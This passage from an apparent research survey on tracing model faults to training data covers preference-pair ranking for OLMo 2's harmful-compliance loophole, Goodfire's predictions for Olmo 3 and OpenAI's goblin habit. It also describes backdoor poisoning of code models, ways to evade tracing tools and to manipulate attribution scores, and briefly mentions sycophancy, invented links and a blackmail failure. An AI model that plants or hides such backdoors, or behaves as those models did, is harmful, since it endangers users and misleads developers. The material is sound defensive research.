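The ranking method compares two kinds of change: the change in the model's behaviour, and the change that each preference pair encourages. It has four steps:

1. Take a prompt p that the model answers with r₀ before preference training and r₁ afterwards. Run both responses through the earlier model and average the activations over each response at one layer. The behaviour vector is a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀).
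2. Do the same for each training pair, which has a prompt q, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. The pair's vector is a(q, r⁺) − a(q, r⁻).
3. Average the behaviour vectors from 150 prompts that show the fault. This average is the probe.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the probe. The similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

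For example, suppose activations have only two dimensions, one for compliance and one for length, and the probe is (3, 0). A pair whose preferred response is more compliant and a little longer might have the vector (2, 1), and so a similarity of 0.89. A pair whose responses differ only in length, (0, 2), scores 0. A pair whose preferred response is a refusal, (−2, 1), scores −0.89.

Xiao and Aranguri checked that the probe captured the right behaviour by adding it to the earlier model's activations. At one strength, this raised compliance from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with an added instruction, and had little effect on requests without one.

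The real similarities ran from about 0.59 down to −0.63. In one of the highest-ranked pairs, the user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The preferred response was the poem and the rejected one was a refusal. In a pair near the bottom, the user asked for a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show, and the preferred response was the refusal. The dataset rewarded opposite reactions to fairly similar requests. Xiao and Aranguri describe the top pairs as mislabelled, but this is partly a judgement about what a chatbot should do, and many people would be happy for it to write the poem.

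Xiao and Aranguri looked for behaviours that nobody had specified. They computed behaviour vectors for a random sample of real user prompts, compared each vector with a random sample of training pairs, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns of scores. In one group, the model learned to put titles in bold, and in another, it learned to give longer replies to "Hi". A third group contained harmful requests that the model had started to comply with.

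According to the paper, this clustering revealed the fault. Xiao and Aranguri are more cautious in a shorter account on the website of Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works. They don't claim that clustering alone would identify the specific loophole. The cluster mixed requests that had an added instruction with ordinary harmful requests, and a person still has to read the clusters and notice the pattern.

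### What retraining showed

The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after each change to the data. It was 7.6% without any change. LESS is the gradient method, and the judge looked for toxicity.

| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 deleted | 12,000 deleted | 30,000 deleted | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
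| LESS | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Probe | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Deleting the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead, so that training favoured the response it had discouraged, reduced the behaviour by 78%. The probe was also the cheapest method to run once built.

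The probe's lead looks smaller when each method is compared at its most effective number of deletions. The judge cut the rate to 3.5% with 3,000 pairs deleted and LESS cut it to 3.1% with 12,000, while the probe needed 30,000 to reach 2.9%. A developer who wanted to keep as much data as possible could reasonably choose the judge.

The judge's results also suggest that the cause was partly concentrated. Deleting the 3,000 pairs it ranked highest, 0.8% of the data, removed more than half of the behaviour. Deleting its next 27,000 choices reduced the behaviour no further. The remaining behaviour apparently came from pairs that didn't look especially toxic, or from so many pairs that enough were left after 30,000 deletions to sustain it.

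Some of the differences in the table are probably noise. Xiao and Aranguri's error margins account for the choice of test prompts but not for random variation between training runs, and random deletion alone gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%.

The swaps are also hard to explain. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its effect on the model, so if effects add up, a swap should change the behaviour about twice as much as a deletion. Yet swapping the probe's top 12,000 pairs lowered the rate by 1.3 percentage points, while deleting them lowered it by 4.3. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that training needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise in the data. That explanation doesn't fit the LESS results as well, because 12,000 swaps lowered the rate slightly more than 12,000 deletions did.

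Part of the 78% reduction also doesn't depend on finding the right pairs. Swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 5.0%, probably because so many wrong labels weaken preference training in general. The maths results support this explanation. Preference training had raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 54% to 72.5%. With 30,000 pairs swapped, the score was 68% to 69.4%, whichever method chose the pairs.

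Deletion did no measurable harm to maths or instruction following. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 6.8% to about 9% after 30,000 deletions, but it also rose when the deletions were random.

### Tracing the fault to its source models

Xiao and Aranguri got their best result by removing data according to which model wrote it. They calculated what share of each source model's preferred responses appeared in the top 3,000 pairs, and removed every pair from the four models with the highest shares. InternLM, GPT-4o and Gemma were among the over-represented models. The most successful version scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 behaviour vectors rather than by their average. Retraining without the four models' pairs lowered the harmful response rate by about 85%, to 1.2%, and the maths score didn't fall.

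Dropping four of 20 models also removes a lot of ordinary data, so a fair control would drop four other models. Still, this is probably the study's most useful result for diffuse failures, because it gives the developer a short list of models to investigate even if the scores for individual pairs are noisy. The developer only needs a record of which model wrote each response.

### Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

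Xiao and Aranguri compared a model before and after training. In June 2026 a larger team at Goodfire tried to predict the effects of a preference dataset before any preference training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* applies their method to Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3.

The method runs both responses in each pair through the model and uses a sparse autoencoder to record which features they activate. It groups related features into concepts, such as refusal or religious language. It also groups the pairs by what their responses discuss, regardless of which response is the preferred one. For each concept and group, it calculates

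Δ = (average of preferred − rejected inside the group) − (the same average outside it).

Suppose a group contains 100 requests for crime fiction, and refusal features appear in 10 of the preferred responses and 60 of the rejected ones. The average difference within the group is then −0.5. If the average difference in the rest of the data is 0.05, Δ is −0.55, and the method predicts that the model will learn to refuse such requests less often. The method compares each group with the rest of the data because preferred responses may activate more features throughout the data, for example because they are longer.

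To test the predictions, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its responses before and after preference training. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed (R² = 0.9). A version of the method that looks for changes on particular kinds of prompts accounted for 58%. Many of those kinds of prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were hard to detect.

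The 90% figure measures the effect of the whole dataset on the model's responses to prompts from that dataset. It doesn't show that deleting the pairs a prediction is based on would prevent the predicted change.

The method is attractive mainly because investigators don't have to specify the behaviour first. *Where do LLM values come from*, which deals with the same task, calls Goodfire's work a good example of predicting the effects of post-training. It contrasts this work with an earlier method, for which investigators must know what type of behaviour to test for.

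### What the team could and couldn't fix

The most serious prediction was that Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards. Some pairs contained a dangerous request framed as fiction or a hypothetical, and the preferred response complied. Preference training did make versions of Llama and Olmo with 7 to 70 billion parameters more likely to comply with harmful requests. It also made them refuse fewer harmless requests, so some of the lost safety came with a general increase in compliance.

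Reward shaping was the most successful remedy. It changes the training objective instead of deleting data. If r is the reward for a response and s measures how strongly an unwanted concept appears in it, training uses

r′ = r − λs,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Of the methods the team tried, this was the only one that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of the improvement in general ability from preference training. A developer can also increase λ to strengthen a safeguard beyond what the data teaches, which filtering can't do.

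Narrower behaviours were harder to fix. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the work, gives several examples. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model supplied more links, almost all of them invented. It praised users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. It also became enthusiastic about a genre of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish, a behaviour that developers would be unlikely to test for.

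The best interventions reduced these behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. For questionable fan fiction, the team deleted the matching preference pairs, but the model still moved towards writing more of it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. Preference training may have amplified something the model had already learned, in which case filtering the preference data could not have removed the source.

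The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. Goodfire expected sycophancy to rise generally, but its broad tests showed little change, and the team found few clearly sycophantic examples outside the physics group. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after preference training.

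Both findings could be correct, because the tests differ and the model in Goodfire's tests already scored high on sycophancy before preference training. The source of the increase may also be hard to see. Olmo's developers made about half of the preference pairs by labeling a large Qwen model's response as preferred and a tiny Qwen model's response as rejected. Training on only those pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training on only the pairs that a GPT judge had helped select. As the paper's title suggests, the pairs may look neutral, so a search for sycophantic concepts could miss them, although comparing the two halves of the dataset points to where the problem is stronger.

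### What open data lets others check

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings because it is building the techniques into Silico, a platform for companies that train models. Ai2, the institute that developed Olmo, published its own account in September 2026 and has an interest in showing that open models are useful.

Outsiders can check both organisations' claims, however, because Ai2 has published the preferred and rejected responses, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and capability tests. Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, says these materials allowed the team to change one part of the pipeline and compare the result with the official model. Anyone with enough computing power can do the same, or retrain without the response pairs that Goodfire blames and see whether the behaviour goes away.

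Outside researchers have begun using the same resources, with less encouraging results. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried variants of Goodfire's activation-based method on Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. Refusal was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. This doesn't contradict the OLMo 2 result, because the experiment used a different stage of training and mostly different behaviours, but it suggests that the method's success with one fault in preference data won't automatically carry over to other data.

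### OpenAI's goblins

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's most detailed public investigation in this way. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and the habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI first looked at where the word "goblin" appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. This pointed to the training for that personality.

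The investigators then compared reinforcement learning responses to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality unintentionally tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

This didn't explain why goblins also appeared when the personality was switched off. OpenAI tracked mentions in both settings during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. Some of the model's own outputs had also gone into later fine-tuning data, where a word search found many examples of goblins and gremlins. The same search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

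OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward, and filtered out training examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training began before the team found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress it. The account doesn't give results for a model trained after the correction, which would be the best test of the explanation.

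Usage statistics, comparisons of rewards and a word search were enough to find this cause. The investigation is still a good example to follow for diffuse failures, because the habit had become common in the training data but much of it came from one mistake in a reward. Ranking individual responses could have returned thousands of goblin metaphors without explaining why the model kept writing them. But OpenAI was lucky that the habit involved a distinctive word it could search for. It would be much harder to find out this way why a model had become slightly too eager to agree.

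### Why these faults were traceable

The OLMo 2 investigation had a much smaller search space than a typical investigation. The fault was almost absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, so Xiao and Aranguri could ignore the pretraining data and search only the preference pairs. They could also measure the behaviour reliably, because a judge model could detect harmful answers and they could sample thousands of them.

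The preference data helped because each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, and subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, such as the topic. Ordinary fine-tuning data has no such comparison built in, and GradDiff needs a clean teacher's answers to make one. This may be one reason activation methods worked on OLMo 2's preference data but mostly failed on Olmo 3's supervised data.

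Many of the responsible pairs also shared a pattern in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. A judge could recognise this pattern, and the probe could represent it as a direction. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal, which makes refusal unusually easy to trace. Both Goodfire studies and Rosser and Lee's one clear success involved refusal, so the positive evidence covers a narrower range of behaviours than a reader might expect from the number of studies.

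Finally, retraining took little enough compute to be a practical way to test the rankings. If each preference pair contains about 1,000 tokens, the dataset has around 380 million tokens, roughly 1/15,000 of the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. The table of OLMo 2 results alone required 24 retrained models. Even so, Xiao and Aranguri tested only one behaviour because each test required a full round of preference training.

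A frontier developer has the data, checkpoints and money to investigate its preference data in the same way. It would have more trouble with a failure like Gemini's blackmail, which lacks most of the advantages of the OLMo 2 case. For such a failure, OLMo 2's source-model test may be a better starting point than its ranking of individual pairs, because a developer can replace all of one source model's responses without knowing which ones caused the harm.

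## Can planted data be traced, and can its author mislead the trace?

OLMo 2's loophole and OpenAI's goblins were accidents. Data that someone plants is often easier to trace, because the attacker usually controls only a small part of the training data. In the experiment described earlier, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that traces a model's insecure code back to the poisoned files behind it. It missed at most 3% of those files in its main tests. But an attacker who expects an investigation may try to mislead it, and several groups have manipulated attribution scores in experiments.

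### From an insecure suggestion to the poisoned files

Code completion models suggest a programmer's next lines. Companies fine-tune them on public code, so an attacker can publish poisoned files in repositories that look popular and wait for a company to collect them. Each file pairs a trigger, such as a certain comment, with insecure code. Gao and colleagues tested three security flaws: building web pages from untrusted input, turning off certificate checks for web requests, and opening a service to every network the machine is on.

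The investigation starts when a user reports a bad suggestion. The company still has its fine-tuning data but hasn't kept any gradients. CodeTracer then works in three stages:

1. A language model (GPT-4.1 by default) reads the user's code and the bad suggestion and writes a "fingerprint". This describes the flaw, gives a simplified version of the code and lists ways of disguising it.
2. A second model, which represents code as vectors, compares the bad snippet with every function in every training file. A file's score is the score of its most similar function, so one malicious function can stand out in a long file. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files.
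3. GPT-4.1 reads each of these files and decides whether it contains the unsafe behaviour in the fingerprint.

Gao and colleagues collected about 1.08 million Python files from GitHub. Most of their tests used 80,000 of these as clean data and added 20 poisoned files, or 140 for one kind of attack. Across eight kinds of attack and all three flaws, CodeTracer missed between 0% and 3% of the poisoned files. It took 47 seconds and cost $0.33 per bad suggestion. It did about as well with 8 million clean files.

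Removing the files that CodeTracer flagged cut the attacks' success rates, which had ranged from 17% to 89%, to 3% or less. This is the most important result because it shows that the flagged files included the cause.

Poisoned files are much easier to find when you know what went wrong. For the web page flaw, Gao and colleagues also tried four tools that search for poisoned files without using a reported suggestion. The tools missed between 47% and 100% of the poisoned files.

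### Innocent files on the list

CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. That is less than 0.1% of the clean data, but most tests had only 20 poisoned files. In one test it found nearly all of the 20 and also flagged 40 clean files, so about two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. A developer could delete every flagged file without much harm, but the list isn't reliable enough to justify accusing whoever wrote a file of sabotage.

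Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that the three flaws are common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate means little unless the clean files include similar code. It also notes that some of the competing tools came from the same research group. One of these, RAGForensics, was designed to find poisoned text in a database that a model searches before it answers. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that it missed less than 3.2% of the poisoned text in that setting. In the CodeTracer tests, it missed between 24% and 89% of the poisoned files. CodeTracer's large lead is therefore partly due to testing other tools on a task they weren't built for.

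A more basic limitation is that CodeTracer doesn't measure any file's effect on the model. It finds files that display the flaw, as an LLM judge would. Gao and colleagues tried to test whether it could pick out the real cause. They planted four kinds of backdoor and triggered only one. CodeTracer missed 1% or 2% of the responsible files, and its reported false positive rate was zero. But if each attack used the usual 20 files, CodeTracer could have flagged all 60 files from the other three attacks and the rate would still round to zero.

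Gao and colleagues also designed two attacks against CodeTracer itself. When they padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code, it missed 5% of the poisoned files, and when they added comments meant to mislead the judge, it missed 2%. They credit the low miss rate under padding to comparing functions separately. That explanation seems incomplete because the padding was inside the malicious functions. A more determined attacker might evade CodeTracer more often.

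In another test, they split a backdoor into pieces of code that were harmless on their own, and CodeTracer missed only 2%. But the pieces were still recognisable as parts of the same flaw. CodeTracer would have little to search for if the data showed no visible trace of its effect. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that data of this kind could survive 11 data-level defences.

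### Claiming too much credit

Most research on manipulating attribution concerns money. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who pays data providers according to their data's influence on the model. For each test example, the 100 training examples with the highest attribution scores earn a fixed payment. A dishonest provider makes small changes to real images or text before submitting them.

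The provider doesn't need to see the model's weights, the attribution scores or anyone else's data. In one version of the attack, the provider knows what kind of data and training method the developer uses. In the other, the provider can only query an earlier model. Both attacks assume that the developer updates the model regularly and keeps most of the old data, so that information about one model is still useful for the next.

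The table shows some results for a provider who could only query the model.

| Model and data | Manipulated data | Share of credit before | Share of credit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | About 1% | 0.98% | 6.31% |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | About 1% | 1.12% | 6.68% |
| ResNet-18, photographs | About 1% | 0.95% | 1.76% |
| NanoGPT, Shakespeare | 20 passages | 0.35% | 0.92% |

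The attack works because many attribution methods tend to give unusual examples high scores. In the image tests, random changes of the same size had much less effect. The gain was much smaller for ResNet-18 than for the two simpler image models, and NanoGPT is a tiny language model, so it is hard to say how much a provider could gain from a frontier developer.

A more recent attack also changes other participants' scores. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, study federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without sharing their raw data. One dishonest participant added a little synthetic data to its training and greatly increased its contribution score. Most honest participants' scores fell, while a few stayed the same or rose slightly. The shared model stayed as accurate as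 before, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the attack. The researchers warn that such distortions could also lead people to misidentify harmful participants, although this attack aimed only to raise the attacker's score.

### When the developer is the manipulator

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies a dishonest model developer. The developer leaves the training data unchanged but chooses the model's weights so that a particular training example gets a high influence score. The influence scores are still correct for the model that the developer hands over.

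Yadav and colleagues tried this with image classifiers on three datasets. They moved the chosen example to the top of the ranking in 64% to 88% of attempts while losing no more than three percentage points of accuracy, and in up to 94% without that limit. They also prove that this is sometimes impossible, because some datasets contain an example that would not rank highly under any model of the kind they studied. Their classifiers were logistic regression models, which are far simpler than language models.

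The result is possible because models that perform almost equally well can have different influential examples. In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied all of a model's weights by the same number. This left every predicted label unchanged but altered the influence scores. When they used those scores to reweight the data for a new model, one measure of its unfairness was up to 16 percentage points worse.

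A company under investigation might prefer to blame web text rather than its own post-training. In principle, it could give auditors a model whose attribution scores point to the web text. It could more easily try several attribution methods and publish only the result that suits it best. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* raises this second risk. Auditors could prevent both by choosing the methods before anyone sees the results and by testing the same model that the public uses.

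### Why safety investigations are a different target

An attribution score s(z) is the example's real effect plus an error:

s(z) = Δ({z}) + e(z).

A dishonest data provider who wants more credit only has to make the error e larger. Hiding a backdoor is harder, because the poisoned example must have a real effect, which makes Δ positive, and e must be negative and about as large to cancel it. Shifting the blame requires positive errors on other people's examples. Wang and colleagues measured inflated credit, but none of these experiments tested whether an attacker could hide a harmful example while keeping its effect on a language model. Existing methods are inaccurate enough that this seems possible, and Yu and colleagues' decoys did displace the real sources from TRAK's rankings.

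Safety investigators also have more chances to notice a false result. A payment scheme may have to score millions of examples automatically, and it can't retrain the model to check every payment. An investigator studying one serious failure can read the highest-ranked files, look up who supplied them and retrain the model without them. But if the deception succeeds, a backdoor could remain in a model that many people use.

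Someone can also mislead an investigation without touching the training data, by reporting a bad suggestion that the model never made. CodeTracer would then look for files with the same flaw and probably find some, because these flaws are common. Gao and colleagues assume that users report honestly, and they suggest human review to catch false reports. A company could also run the reported prompt through its own model several times. If the model never produces the insecure code, the report may be false.

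### Combining methods and checking by retraining

Using two attribution methods helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each independently misses 10% of the poisoned files. Investigators who check every file flagged by either method would miss 1%, while those who check only files flagged by both would miss 19% but accuse fewer innocent authors. *TraceGuard* (2026) takes the second approach, filtering data according to whether rankings based on several features agree.

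Different attribution methods may make the same mistakes, though. In one version of their attack, Wang and colleagues designed the changes using GradDot, the simplest gradient method. The changes also raised the provider's credit under influence functions, TRAK and a method based on the Shapley value. Using several such methods may therefore protect against manipulation little better than using one. A judge model or a record of who supplied each file would add a more independent check.

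Another defence is to work out which rankings an attacker could change. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculate whether a limited change to the training data could reverse the order of two examples. They tested this on TRAK's rankings for a ResNet-18 image model. They couldn't guarantee the order of any pair with an ordinary measure of distance, but could guarantee 68.7% of pairs with a measure based on the model's own features. This is progress, but the guarantee covers only small changes, and changes in the most sensitive directions count as large under the new measure, so an attacker could choose a change that the guarantee doesn't cover.

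Self-influence measures how unusual a training example is to the model. When Li and colleagues ranked the training data by self-influence, the top 20% contained 94.1% of the incorrectly labelled images. Ranking by self-influence might also catch providers who inflate their credit by submitting unusual data, although wrong labels are easier to spot than changes designed to look normal.

Retraining is the strongest check on inflated credit, because it measures Δ directly. If a provider's examples have high scores but retraining without them makes little difference, the scores are probably wrong, unless other examples have the same effect. Retraining would also help with a dishonest developer, if someone else does it. Yadav and colleagues suggest asking the developer for a cryptographic proof of honest training, or checking that the model is at a minimum of its loss. The second check wouldn't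 work for large language models, because their training normally stops before reaching a minimum.

All of these checks are weaker when the attacker spreads the influence across many examples. No single example needs to look unusual, and requiring several methods to agree may discard most of the weak evidence. A backdoor can also survive a very accurate trace if the attacker plants more documents than it needs. If any 250 of 10,000 planted documents are enough, a tool that misses 3% leaves 300. The backdoor would still work after the rest were deleted, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the deleted documents were harmless.

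*TraceGuard* gives some reason to hope that planted data can be traced. It argues that an attack can succeed only if its examples together change what the model learns, so some of them must share a pattern that is either frequent or strong. The pattern might still be invisible to a reader and too weak to detect in any one example. An investigator would then have to combine evidence from a group of examples, and would need a way to decide which examples belong together.

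### Records of where the data came from

Provenance records can supply those groups. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes Poison Fountain, a real online feed that generates a new poisoned document for each request. The researchers collected 2,000 documents and looked for distinctive text they could search for elsewhere. Every defect they confirmed by hand, such as a Python version that doesn't exist, appeared only once, so searching the web for one would not show where the feed had spread. They instead found evidence of the feed in the records of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

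A developer with similar records could remove everything from the feed even if it recognised none of the defects. The records show only that a crawler collected the documents, so the developer would still have to retrain without them to find out whether they affected a model. That test works even if each document contributes very little, because it removes the whole source at once.

Grouping by source can fail if the attacker uses many sources. *UTrace* (2024) discusses an earlier method that sorts suspicious examples into clusters and makes the model unlearn one cluster at a time. If the attack still works afterwards, the method treats that cluster as harmless. It is less effective when the attacker spreads the poison across several contributors' datasets. One likely reason is that if two clusters can each sustain the attack alone, the attack survives the unlearning of either one, so the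 method treats both as harmless.

*UTrace* and *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) both propose tracing contributors instead of individual examples. The second assumes that the attacker hasn't compromised the server. Tracing contributors combines the evidence from all of each contributor's data, but an attacker with hundreds of unconnected accounts could still divide the influence among them. The developer would then have to find something the accounts have in common, such as when they appeared or which model wrote their files, and test the effect of removing all their data at once.
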